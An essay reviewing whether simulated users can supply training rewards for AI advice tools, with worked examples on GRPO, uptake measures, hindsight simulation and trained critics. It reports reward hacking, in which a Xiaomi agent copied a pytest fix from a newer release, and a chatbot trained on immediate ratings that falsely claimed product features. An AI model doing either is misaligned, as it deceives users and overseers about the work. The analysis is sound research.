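# Can simulated users make judgment-support tools as trainable as autonomous agents?

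## Why agents get a cheap reward and advice does not

A simulated user is a model that stands in for a person while developers train or test an AI system. Researchers have long used such models for narrow purposes, such as predicting which search result a visitor will click. A more ambitious use is to supply the training score for judgment-support tools, which are AI systems that advise, question or explain things to a person who makes the decision. One example is a chatbot that helps someone decide whether to see a doctor about a headache.

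Autonomous agents, which carry out a task themselves, are much easier to train than tools that give people advice. Developers score an agent on its finished result, and for many tasks a program can do the scoring. Advice has no comparable score, because its value depends on what the person does with it.

### How a checked result trains a model

A language model first learns to predict text and is later trained by reinforcement learning, which scores its attempts. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, the model produces several answers to each of many questions, the training program shifts the model towards the correct ones, and the cycle repeats, often with the same questions. When a program computes the score by checking a result, the score is called a verifiable reward. For a maths problem, the program can extract the final number and compare it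 with the known answer. For code, it runs unit tests, which feed the candidate program known inputs and check the outputs. In Lambert's example, a function that should return Fibonacci numbers gets a reward of 1 if it gives 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and a reward of 0 if any of the three is wrong. The tests accept any program that behaves correctly, so nobody has to write down every acceptable solution.

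One widely used way of turning these scores into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares attempts at the same task with one another. Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug and only the second attempt passes the tests, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage":

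advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The successful attempt gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73. Each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The training program applies each attempt's number to every word fragment in it, which makes the text of the second attempt more likely and the text of the other three less likely. Two further terms in the full formula stop a single update from changing the model too much. If three of the four attempts had passed, each pass would have received only 0.58, so a rare success on a hard task counts for more than a routine one.

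If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. The method therefore needs many attempts at each task and a score that distinguishes between them. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) proposes a way to keep the attempts different enough to learn from.

Coding offers both automatic grading and plentiful tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Each training step used 1,568 tasks in coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity, with sixteen attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. Programs and other models graded the attempts. The run for the larger model cost $2.6 million, and grading took 12.7% of the computing cost. Over that run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from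 58.4 to 72.6. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another model, describes more than 10,000 checkable coding environments built from real bug reports and their fixes, in nine programming languages.

The best-known measure of agents' current abilities is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, defines it as the length of task, in human-expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's original plot showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).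 The November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Reinforcement learning drove gains in coding and maths, but not all of them, since the underlying models were improving too. The Xiaomi result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better, because the run starts and ends with the same model.

Progress looks weaker where no program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests, though, measured the model's own judgment rather than its ability to help someone else judge.

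Even a checkable reward needs safeguards. One of Xiaomi's agents, asked to repair a fault in the software library pytest, installed a newer release that already contained the fix and read the answer there. A copied fix can pass the tests, and training would then reinforce the copying. Lambert considers models in maths and code robust to over-optimization, in which training raises the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Given Xiaomi's logs, that seems slightly optimistic. Still, the engineers could see from the logs what the agent had done and fix the problem. They deleted the later code history, cut off network access and had a second agent search for leaks until it found no more.

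### What happens to a piece of advice

Someone with a sudden severe headache might describe it to a chatbot and ask what to do. They read the reply and decide whether to rest, book an appointment or go to hospital. Some time later, it becomes clear whether the headache was harmless.

To make scoring as easy as possible, suppose the case is a written one and doctors have already agreed on the right course of action. A program can then check whether the chatbot's reply names the right condition. It can also compare the person's final choice with the doctors' answer, which gives a simple measure of decision quality. But it cannot compute uptake, the step from the reply to the choice, in which a person may ignore the advice, misread it or follow it when it is wrong. The same reply may lead one reader to go to hospital and another to stay in bed, so automatic scoring fails at this step even though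 the right answer is known.

Advice could be scored on the reply alone if good replies reliably produced good decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested something close to that assumption in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action. Participants were randomly assigned to use either a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or another source. Language models already had nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but the researchers concluded that the models were not ready for direct patient care. When they read 30 of the conversations, Nature Asia (2026) reports, they saw that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes produced misleading information.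 The person therefore affects the result both by describing the symptoms and by acting on the reply, and a licensing exam tests neither. The three models are old by now, and a newer one might ask better questions, but an exam score would not show whether it did.

Developers already train models on answers that no program can check. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers provides the score. In Lambert's example, an explanation of opportunity cost, the reward model has to score clarity, accuracy and helpfulness without a definitive right answer. This training produces pleasant, readable advice. But a rating of an answer is a poor guide to what the rater would do next, since a patient can find an explanation clear and still stay home when they should not.

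The lack of an exact test is only part of the problem. *MiMo-V2.6* includes open-ended design tasks such as building a website, for which other models compare the finished pages and reward the better ones. These models may judge design poorly, but they have a finished page to judge. With advice, the grader has to judge a decision, so someone must make that decision first.

Advice is also harder to score outside written cases. The outcome of a real headache may take days to appear, and even then nobody learns what would have happened if the chatbot had said something else.

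Developers could pay people to read every draft of the advice, but at one reading per participant, a single training step of Xiaomi's size would need as many participants as nineteen studies the size of Bean and colleagues'. Xiaomi's steps are unusually large and a smaller run could use fewer readings, so cost alone might not be decisive. I think the harder obstacle is that GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Four attempts at a bug all start from the same files because the training program restores them each time, but a patient who has read the first draft can't unread it before reading the second. Four different patients could each read one draft, but their decisions would differ partly because the patients differ, and it takes many more readers to separate that from the effect of the drafts.

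### Three kinds of simulated reader

A simulated user removes both obstacles in principle, because it costs little to run and a program can reset it between drafts. Lin and Tomlin have argued for using user simulators in training for broadly these reasons. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, describe the aim as an agent that can reproduce every action a specific user may take on a specific task with a specific system. Nobody has built such an agent, but researchers do build three main kinds of simulator.

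The role-played simulator is the easiest kind to make. It is a general language model instructed to act as a person, such as a worried 45-year-old with a headache and no medical training. It needs no data from real patients and can hold a whole conversation. Balog and Zhai warn that simulators built on language models are prone to "behavioural hallucination" and that developers struggle to hold them to human limits of reasoning. The second weakness could matter a great deal for medical advice, because a model trained on many medical texts may correctly interpret a muddled reply that would confuse a real patient, and the reply would then earn a high reward.

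A fine-tuned simulator also starts from a language model, but developers train it further on messages that real people wrote. It should pick up habits that a role-player misses, such as forgetting to mention when the headache began. However, developers need real conversations to train it, and a simulator that writes like a patient may not make the decisions a patient would.

The decision predictor takes the advice and outputs only the probability of each decision a person might make after reading it, without simulating a conversation. It might give 0.5 for resting at home, 0.3 for booking an appointment and 0.2 for going to hospital. It descends from the click predictors of search research, which Balog and Zhai describe as highly accurate but needing large amounts of interaction data and generalizing badly beyond it. The probability of the right choice can serve directly as the reward. If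 hospital is the right choice, this draft of the advice scores 0.2, and another draft that raises the probability to 0.5 scores 0.5. (A full account of the advice's value would also subtract what the person would have achieved without it.) GRPO can use these scores just as it uses test results.

All three give the training program a number for each draft, but a unit test can't check whether that number is informative about real patients.

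### Evaluating people and AI together

Much of the interest in simulated users comes from researchers who want to change how the field measures AI. In the position paper *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together, whereas most benchmarks test the system alone. They expect joint tests to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly and to steer development towards helping people rather than replacing them.

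On the project's page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab expresses the idea as a production function, Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget, L is minutes of human time and Y is the team's performance. An evaluator measures the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the two together, f(K, L). In the headache example, what matters is how much better people decide with the chatbot than without it, which is the gap between f(K, L) and f(0, L). An ordinary benchmark measures only f(K, 0). Haupt complains that developers improve whatever they measure, so "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

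The design allows simulated humans to replace the person. But the Lab says centaur evaluations are still rare partly because there are no "widely trusted 'human simulators'", human studies are costly, and machine-learning teams have little experience running them. It thinks existing simulators would create a large gap between simulation and reality.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case and are more specific about what human surrogates are good for. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate by itself could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people struggled to predict what the more complex model would do. They propose three tiers of evaluation: cheap standalone benchmarks for basic screening, human surrogates for iterating quickly on a design, and real participants before deployment.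 They want researchers to invest in surrogates but would not let surrogates replace real participants, because they suspect that current ones, built on language models, underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotional states and the diversity of real users.

Screening depends less on the surrogate's accuracy than training does. A developer who screens ten versions of a chatbot needs the surrogate to rank them only roughly correctly, and a later study with people can catch a mistake. A training run makes thousands of comparisons at every step and moves the model towards whatever the surrogate rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. If the surrogate overreacts to alarming language, the chatbot will learn to use such language. Kulveit and colleagues write that one must know that a signal measures what one claims "before one optimises against it". They are discussing signals that developers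 might extract from interaction logs, but the same condition surely applies to a simulated patient.

They think their programme is still viable despite the problem. Good benchmarks for human-AI teams would give developers a reason to improve team performance by other means, such as better software around the model or better choice of data, and they expect wider use of surrogates to draw attention to the surrogates' faults. This argument is reasonable for evaluation but less reassuring for anyone who wants to train on a surrogate now. The medical study gives some reason for caution, because Bean and colleagues concluded that pairing people with language models caused problems that existing simulated interactions had failed to predict.

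## What a reward based on uptake should measure

The reward in the headache example was the probability of the right choice, which treats all wrong choices as equally bad. A fuller definition from decision theory values advice by how much it improves the decision.

### The value of one piece of advice

Let x be the case, y the true answer, e the advice and a an action the person might take. P(a | x, e) is the probability that the person takes that action after reading the advice, and P(a | x) is the probability without it. U(a, y) is the action's utility, a number for how good the action is given the true answer. The value of the advice is:

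value of e = Σ P(a | x, e) × U(a, y) − Σ P(a | x) × U(a, y)

Each sum runs over all the actions open to the person. The first sum is the expected utility of the decision with the advice, and the second is the expected utility without it. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the first sum as the training target for a system that writes explanations.

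Suppose the headache comes from a bleed in the brain, so hospital is the right choice. A doctor gives going to hospital a utility of 1, booking an appointment 0.4 and resting at home 0. If 10% of patients would go to hospital unaided and 30% would book an appointment, their expected utility is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22. A first draft of the advice raises the hospital share to 20% and leaves the appointment share at 30%, which raises expected utility to 0.32, a gain of 0.10. With a rewrite, only 15% go to hospital but 75% book an appointment, so expected utility is 0.45, a gain of 0.23. A reward based only on the share who choose hospital would still be higher for the first draft. If the doctor gave the appointment a utility of 0.1 instead, the first draft would also have a slightly higher expected utility. Someone has to choose these utilities, since even a perfect simulated patient would not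 determine them.

The second sum is the same for every draft on a given case. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change GRPO's advantages, so a training run can leave it out. The second sum still matters when deciding whether to give advice at all, because if four drafts all leave patients worse off than silence would, GRPO still reinforces the least harmful of them.

Even informative advice can have negative value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves this for squared error and a family of similar measures of loss. The benefit of AI advice equals what an ideal reasoner with the person's existing knowledge would gain from it, minus a penalty for the person's misuse of it. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people.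 A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If the two draw on different evidence, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance, so the AI's flag is very useful to the doctor.

If the AI in this example merely repeats what the doctor has already seen on the same scan, the second flag adds nothing and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. But a doctor who takes it for independent confirmation will put the chance at 83.1% and may treat a healthy patient. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. A simulated doctor that combined evidence perfectly would never make it, so using one to compute the reward would overvalue the advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a measure of the most a signal could add to the decisions people already make, but a reward should measure the benefit people actually get.

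Apart from the chosen utilities, the first sum contains two unknowns: the true answer, y, and the person's response, P(a | x, e). A simulated user supplies only the response, so the true answer has to come from another source, such as a panel of doctors or a record of what later happened to the patient. If the panel's answer is wrong, an accurate simulated user can't correct it and may make it more harmful, because training will find the wording that best steers real patients towards the wrong choice. If a developer uses the same language model to play the patient and judge which choice was right, the model's medical mistakes become part of the reward.

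### Four meanings of uptake

Studies of advice measure at least four things that a developer might call uptake. Acceptance is whether the person follows the advice. Preference is how much they like it when they read it. Decision quality is how good their final choice is, and satisfaction is how they feel about the advice once they know the outcome. A patient with a bleed might follow a chatbot's suggestion to rest, rate it highly for its calm tone, and be furious a week later when they learn about the bleed. Another patient might go to hospital, learn that the scan is clear and resent the wasted night, though any doctor would have sent them there.

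Attitudes are a weak guide to behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation. People can even give the least favourable ratings to the design that helps them most, as they did in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Shu and colleagues.

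Acceptance looks more promising, since it is at least a behaviour. A constructed example shows what goes wrong. An AI system makes yes-or-no recommendations that are right 70% of the time. A developer compares two policies, which here means two ways of presenting the same recommendations:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that people accept | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendations that people accept | 95% | 40% |
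| Overall acceptance | 95% | 75% |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 81% |

Under policy A, people decide correctly 68% of the time, by accepting a right recommendation (0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665) or rejecting a wrong one (0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015). They would do slightly better, at 70%, by accepting everything. Under policy B, the same calculation gives 0.63 + 0.18, or 81%. Rewarding acceptance would therefore favor policy A, even though people decide correctly less often under it, by 13 percentage points.

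The 81% depends on the yes-or-no format, in which anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. With many options, people might reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another. Policy B is still better if people who reject wrong advice find the right answer more than about 21% of the time. Below that, policy A is better because its readers reject less of the right advice. A simulated user therefore has to predict both whether people follow the advice and what they do when they don't.

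Acceptance often looks like a good measure because most advice is right. If people accept right and wrong recommendations equally often, as under policy A, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.4 points of correct decisions, even though no one gets better at spotting mistakes. Something similar seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations to AI advice improved the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the advice more, with no detectable difference between correct and incorrect advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice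 from bad.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers usually call the behaviour they want appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of it. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI and eight measured how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the AI was right. Ten used two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started with the right answer keep it against wrong advice. Both require people to answer once before they see the advice, so a simulated user that only reads the advice and decides can't reproduce them.

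The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced more correct switching than explanations that only listed features, by 0.3% to 32.9%. But people who saw explanations with examples were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6%. These ranges are wide, but the results show how a developer could report success by citing only the measure that improved.

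*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the usual definition for judging people by facts they could not have known. If someone is right 60% of the time alone, uses a system that is right 70% of the time, and cannot tell which recommendations are bad, the best they can do is accept them all. The usual definition would still count every wrong recommendation they accept as over-reliance.

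Guo and colleagues instead split the loss into the part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the part caused by following it on the wrong occasions. A simplified version of this split works on the constructed example if we assume that an ideal reader could spot every bad recommendation. If this reader had to accept 95% of recommendations, as under policy A, the 5% rejected would all be bad, and the reader would get 75% right. Policy A loses 25 points because readers accept too often and 7 more because they reject the wrong recommendations. For policy B the figures are 5 and 14. People who misjudge how often the AI is right may only need to see its accuracy, while people who can't tell its good advice from its bad need stronger incentives to think or clearer information. The value formula includes both losses, so a developer can train on it without first settling what appropriate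 reliance means.

Rewarding people for resisting advice fails in much the same way as rewarding them for accepting it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model in which checking an answer takes effort. If a right answer is worth £10 more to someone than a wrong one, and they value the effort of checking at £1, they will rationally accept advice that is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than their own judgment. The researchers gave 180 people distorted photographs to classify with AI help. One group earned a fixed bonus for each correct answer they worked out themselves. Acceptance fell from 50.5% to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many participants chose to "solve" a picture and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Accuracy rose to 65.3% in another group, which could earn a bonus only on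 pictures where the AI had low confidence. On pictures that people classify better than the AI, that group scored 57.3%, compared with 49.9% without a bonus.

The effort model also shows that the reward may omit the reader's time. If U counts only correct decisions, training may favour an explanation that takes ten minutes to read and improves the decision by one point. Patients would reasonably skip it. U should include reading time, or the simulated user should stop reading when people would.

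### Asking people after the outcome

Unlike the other measures, satisfaction after the outcome doesn't require a developer to know in advance what the person wants, because the person supplies the utilities. The drawback is that the developer has to wait for the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, removes this delay by simulating the outcome.

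In ordinary training on human feedback, someone rates a conversation as soon as it ends. The rating depends partly on how well the rater expects things to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. RLHS delays the rating until a simulated user has made a decision, such as buying a television, and a language model serving as a "world model" has generated the consequence, such as the discovery that the television lacks 8K resolution. A human or simulated evaluator then rates the conversation knowing the consequence.

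Liang and colleagues express the difference with two expected values. The foresight value averages the user's utility over the user's beliefs about the world after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence. The hindsight value averages it over what the world model predicts. The world model may be wrong about televisions, but the developer can keep the conversation out of its prompt so that the chatbot can't add to its errors. The chatbot still influences what the user decides, as any adviser should, but making a bad purchase sound good doesn't increase its reward.

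The paper also has a theorem about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. It assumes bounded rewards, a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight, and an evaluator who usually, but not always, prefers the better outcome. If the evaluator sees N steps past the conversation, the error in the comparison is at most γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and less than 0.05 when N is 50. As N grows, the evaluator's choices become arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw everything. The theorem does not limit the errors introduced when the world model generates the outcome. The paper instead addresses those with an experiment in which a much smaller world model worked nearly as well.

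The main test was a simulated shop where the customer had one firm requirement and could choose among three products, but only the chatbot could see their features. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When Liang and colleagues trained one model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

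They then tested chatbots built on Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

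People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart when they first rated them, even though one led most of its buyers to purchases they regretted. This is strong evidence against using preference as the training target, at least where the chatbot knows things that the user can't check. The result is also encouraging for simulated users, because training without human ratings still benefited real people. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time. But the task was easy to simulate. Participants were given a requirement, picked from prepared questions and lost no money. The researchers also wrote the product table, so they always knew the correct answer.

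Even with hindsight, satisfaction is a different target from decision quality. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualify, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight calls the $950 one the only option. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust and has no reason to complain. True utility is 770 ÷ 950, or 0.81, whereas the cheaper model would have scored 1. This version of the method revealed only how the purchase turned out. A fuller version also reveals information about the alternatives, which is easy in a simulation.

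### Advice that people follow only sometimes

A consultation often leads to several decisions, and the best plan can be bad advice if the person follows only part of it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models someone who follows a recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they usually do. Its smallest example has five states and can be read as a doctor's choice between a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better if the doctor also manages the next step in the new way. A doctor who starts the new treatment and then falls back on old habits harms the patient.

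With the discount factor in the paper's illustration, the familiar treatment has a total return of 0.5, and the new one has a total return of 0.55 if the doctor always follows the advice. If the doctor follows each piece of advice with probability θ, the return is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95). At θ = 0.5 it is 0.275, a little over half the return with no advice, and even at θ = 0.9 it is 0.455. Only doctors who follow the advice more than 95% of the time gain from it, so the tool should recommend that everyone else stay with the familiar treatment.

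In a larger simulation about when to repair a machine, advice that assumed full obedience lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was never to repair. In a simulated drug-dosing problem, the loss was at most 6.52% when the doctor's habit was always to give the low dose, and close to zero when it was always to give the high dose. A designer therefore has to know what people do when they ignore the advice, while the exact value of θ matters less. If the designer knows only a range for θ, the plan for the lowest value in that range has the best worst case, so a cautious estimate of obedience may be enough for simulated users.

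None of this changes the best recommendation for separate one-off decisions, such as choosing one treatment for each patient in a queue of unrelated patients. If people sometimes ignore the advice, it only does less good. But this assumes that people follow every recommendation equally often, which is unlikely when patients are frightened. If 30% would go to hospital when told to, 80% would book an appointment when told to, and the rest would stay at home, the two instructions are worth 0.30 and 0.32 under the utilities from earlier. The reward would therefore favour telling patients to book an appointment, even though they should go to hospital.

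A good doctor sometimes makes that compromise openly. A chatbot that made it without telling patients would be giving them advice that was second-best on the available evidence, and many would object if they knew. But adjusting advice to what people are likely to follow can be harmless. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work at Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends box sizes and workers often override it. Changing the recommendations that workers were likely to override reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. One possible safeguard for medical advice is to keep the recommendation fixed and reward only changes in explanation and emphasis. A separate problem is that training against a simulated user could still teach manipulation within those limits.

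### Career choices and lost skills

The value formula requires a true answer, and many of the questions people bring to chatbots have none. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments as areas without clear benchmarks. When someone is deciding whether to leave nursing for law, there is no correct answer y to compare the decision with. Whether the person accepts the advice can't replace y, because AI advice can sway people's moral judgments even when it is inconsistent, according to earlier research reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

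Satisfaction after the outcome is hard to use as a reward because a career changes the person who later does the rating. After ten years in law, the former nurse may value what lawyers value, and might have been just as content after ten more years in nursing. A simulated user could rate either life, but developers would have nothing to check the rating against. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of course advice by giving each simulated student a definite requirement. Developers could similarly score the parts of a career decision that have right answers, such as whether the nurse knows the cost of a law degree and the usual working hours in law, and whether they can state the best case for staying in nursing. This reward would measure how well informed the choice is without scoring the choice itself.

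Other effects appear only over many decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance on a particular answer from dependence, a habit of letting the system do one's thinking, which can erode skill. The value formula can count this erosion as a gain. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly alone and 80% with an AI system, so the formula values the advice at 20 points. After a year of relying on the system, the doctor gets 50% right alone and still 80% with it. The measured value has risen to 30 points, though patients are no better off and the doctor is less skilled. A developer could prevent this by keeping the doctor's original 60% as the baseline. To penalize the lost skill, the developer would also have to test doctors periodically without the system and include those results in the reward. A simulated user would then have to lose skills at the rate people do, which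 a model can't do if it starts each case with no memory of earlier ones.

Scoring each person separately also misses what happens when millions of people consult the same system. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which writers who used a language model produced less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it. Each writer might have had good reason to accept the model's suggestions. The same could happen with career advice if a chatbot gave thousands of nurses an equally sound case for the same few law schools.

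## Training advice when the reader is another AI system

Two problems could prevent developers from training an advice-giving model on the results of its advice. First, it may be too hard to tell how much the advice helped, because the reader takes many further steps and might have succeeded or failed anyway. Second, a simulated reader may not behave like a person. If training against simulated patients failed, either problem could be the cause. When the reader is itself an AI system, the second problem disappears, because a developer can run the actual reader thousands of times and return it to the moment before it saw the advice.

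### How CADDIE scores advice

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, did this with a method called CADDIE. They trained a small language model, the critic, to advise an agent partway through a task. Many of the tasks came from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each require facts from several documents. Training on these questions works as follows:

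1. The agent starts work on a question. Its own weights stay frozen throughout, so only the critic learns.
2. The training program interrupts the agent at a random step between the first and the tenth.
3. The critic reads everything the agent has done so far and writes sixteen different critiques, each with a short analysis and some advice.
4. The program makes sixteen copies of the interrupted attempt, adds one critique to each, and lets the agent carry on to the end.
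5. A critique scores 1 if the agent that read it gives the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
6. A variant of GRPO makes the critiques that beat the group's average more likely.

Nobody has to label good and bad advice or write example critiques. But the score is noisy because an agent can succeed by luck after bad advice. If a critique gives the agent a 50% chance of success, the score from one continuation has a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging five continuations reduces it to 0.22. Polezhaev and colleagues tried five continuations per critique, but the final performance was similar, so they used one in their main experiments. The noise seems to average out over many questions.

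They trained separate critics for MuSiQue with 20 supplied passages, MuSiQue with Wikipedia search, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent and the critic both started as the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed:

| Source of advice | Supplied passages | Wikipedia search | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
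| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, a larger model, untrained | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Critic trained with CADDIE | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

Training the critic roughly doubled the agent's success rate in all three settings, though the trained critic's lead over Kimi K3 with Wikipedia search is within the margin of error. On the household chores, the untrained small critic made the agent slightly worse.

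Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the agent itself on the supplied-passage questions, without a critic, and it reached 49.7%. Advice was therefore almost as trainable as the agent on these questions. The gains from the two kinds of training also add up, since a new critic trained on the improved agent raised the agent's score to 63.6%.

Each training run used eight H100 graphics processors, and the question-answering critics needed about 2,000 steps. Copying the interrupted attempt can be harder than supplying the computing power. A search through a fixed set of documents is easy to replay, but a software task may require saving every file and the state of every running process, and an outside service may have no way to restore an earlier state.

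### Advice depends on its reader

The improved agent's score rose by 14 points with the critic trained on that agent, but by only 2 points with the critic trained on the original agent, so even two versions of one model can require different advice.

An experiment on DeepDive, a set of questions that require web searches, suggests why. The small agent, which tended to stop before it had enough evidence, did best when the critic suggested a specific further search. The larger Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and did best when told to answer. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the agents chose when to ask for help, but they fit the broader results. With supplied passages, critics trained on the small agent helped all three of the other models tested, including Kimi K3, whose score rose from 38.6% to 51.0%. On DeepDive, though, a critic trained on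 the small agent lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score from 48.8% to 44.5%.

If critics lose some of their value when they advise a different language model, they could lose more when they advise a person. The agents were also unusually receptive. Their instructions on MuSiQue described the critic as "a very important tool" and suggested consulting it at least once, whereas patients reading a chatbot's advice get no such instructions.

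Training with a receptive reader can also teach the critic to write solutions instead of hints. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried CADDIE on maths problems, the critic began to supply complete solutions after a few hundred training steps. Suppose a good hint lets the agent solve a problem 70% of the time. The hint has an expected reward of 0.7, whereas a correct solution that the agent always copies has a reward of 1, so training favours the solution. Supplying a complete solution is harder on tasks that require further searches or actions, since the critic can't know what the agent will find.

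Even on those tasks, the critic sometimes gave the answer. In one DeepDive example, the agent had already found the title of the paper it was looking for, and the critic told it to submit that title, although the critic's general instructions were to let the agent complete the task. This was good advice. When an untrained critic instead sent the agent to check an irrelevant university affiliation, the agent ran out of budget. A simulated patient who always obeyed would similarly reward a tool for saying "go to hospital now" over giving any explanation. That may be right for a suspected bleed in the brain, but it would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to help people think through a decision.

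### Small advisers for large models

Developers often train an adviser because they can't train the reader, since companies usually sell access to their best models without releasing the weights. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Advisor Models, a method first released in 2025. A small open model writes advice for each task, a closed model carries out the task, and the closed model's result is the adviser's reward. The method scores advice by the whole attempt, whereas CADDIE compares several pieces of advice from the same point partway through an attempt. Scoring the whole attempt makes credit harder to assign but avoids having to restore an interrupted task.

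One experiment aimed to make a coding agent faster without making it less reliable. The agent fixed problems in a Python library, and the adviser wrote new advice every five steps. An unsolved problem earned 0, as did any attempt that reached 40 steps. A solved one earned:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) ÷ 40

A fix in 10 steps scored 0.875 and a fix in 30 steps scored 0.625. Even a slow success scored higher than a quick failure. On 49 test problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone solved 61.2% and took 19.1 steps on average. An untrained adviser cut the average to 13.7 steps but lowered the success rate to 52.6%. With the trained adviser, the agent took 14.4 steps and again solved 61.2%.

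The advice became shorter and more concrete. For a bug in a property called "statistics", the untrained adviser wrote a four-part plan that included a guess at the fix. After training, it told the agent to inspect that property and gave a one-line command for finding every mention of it in the code.

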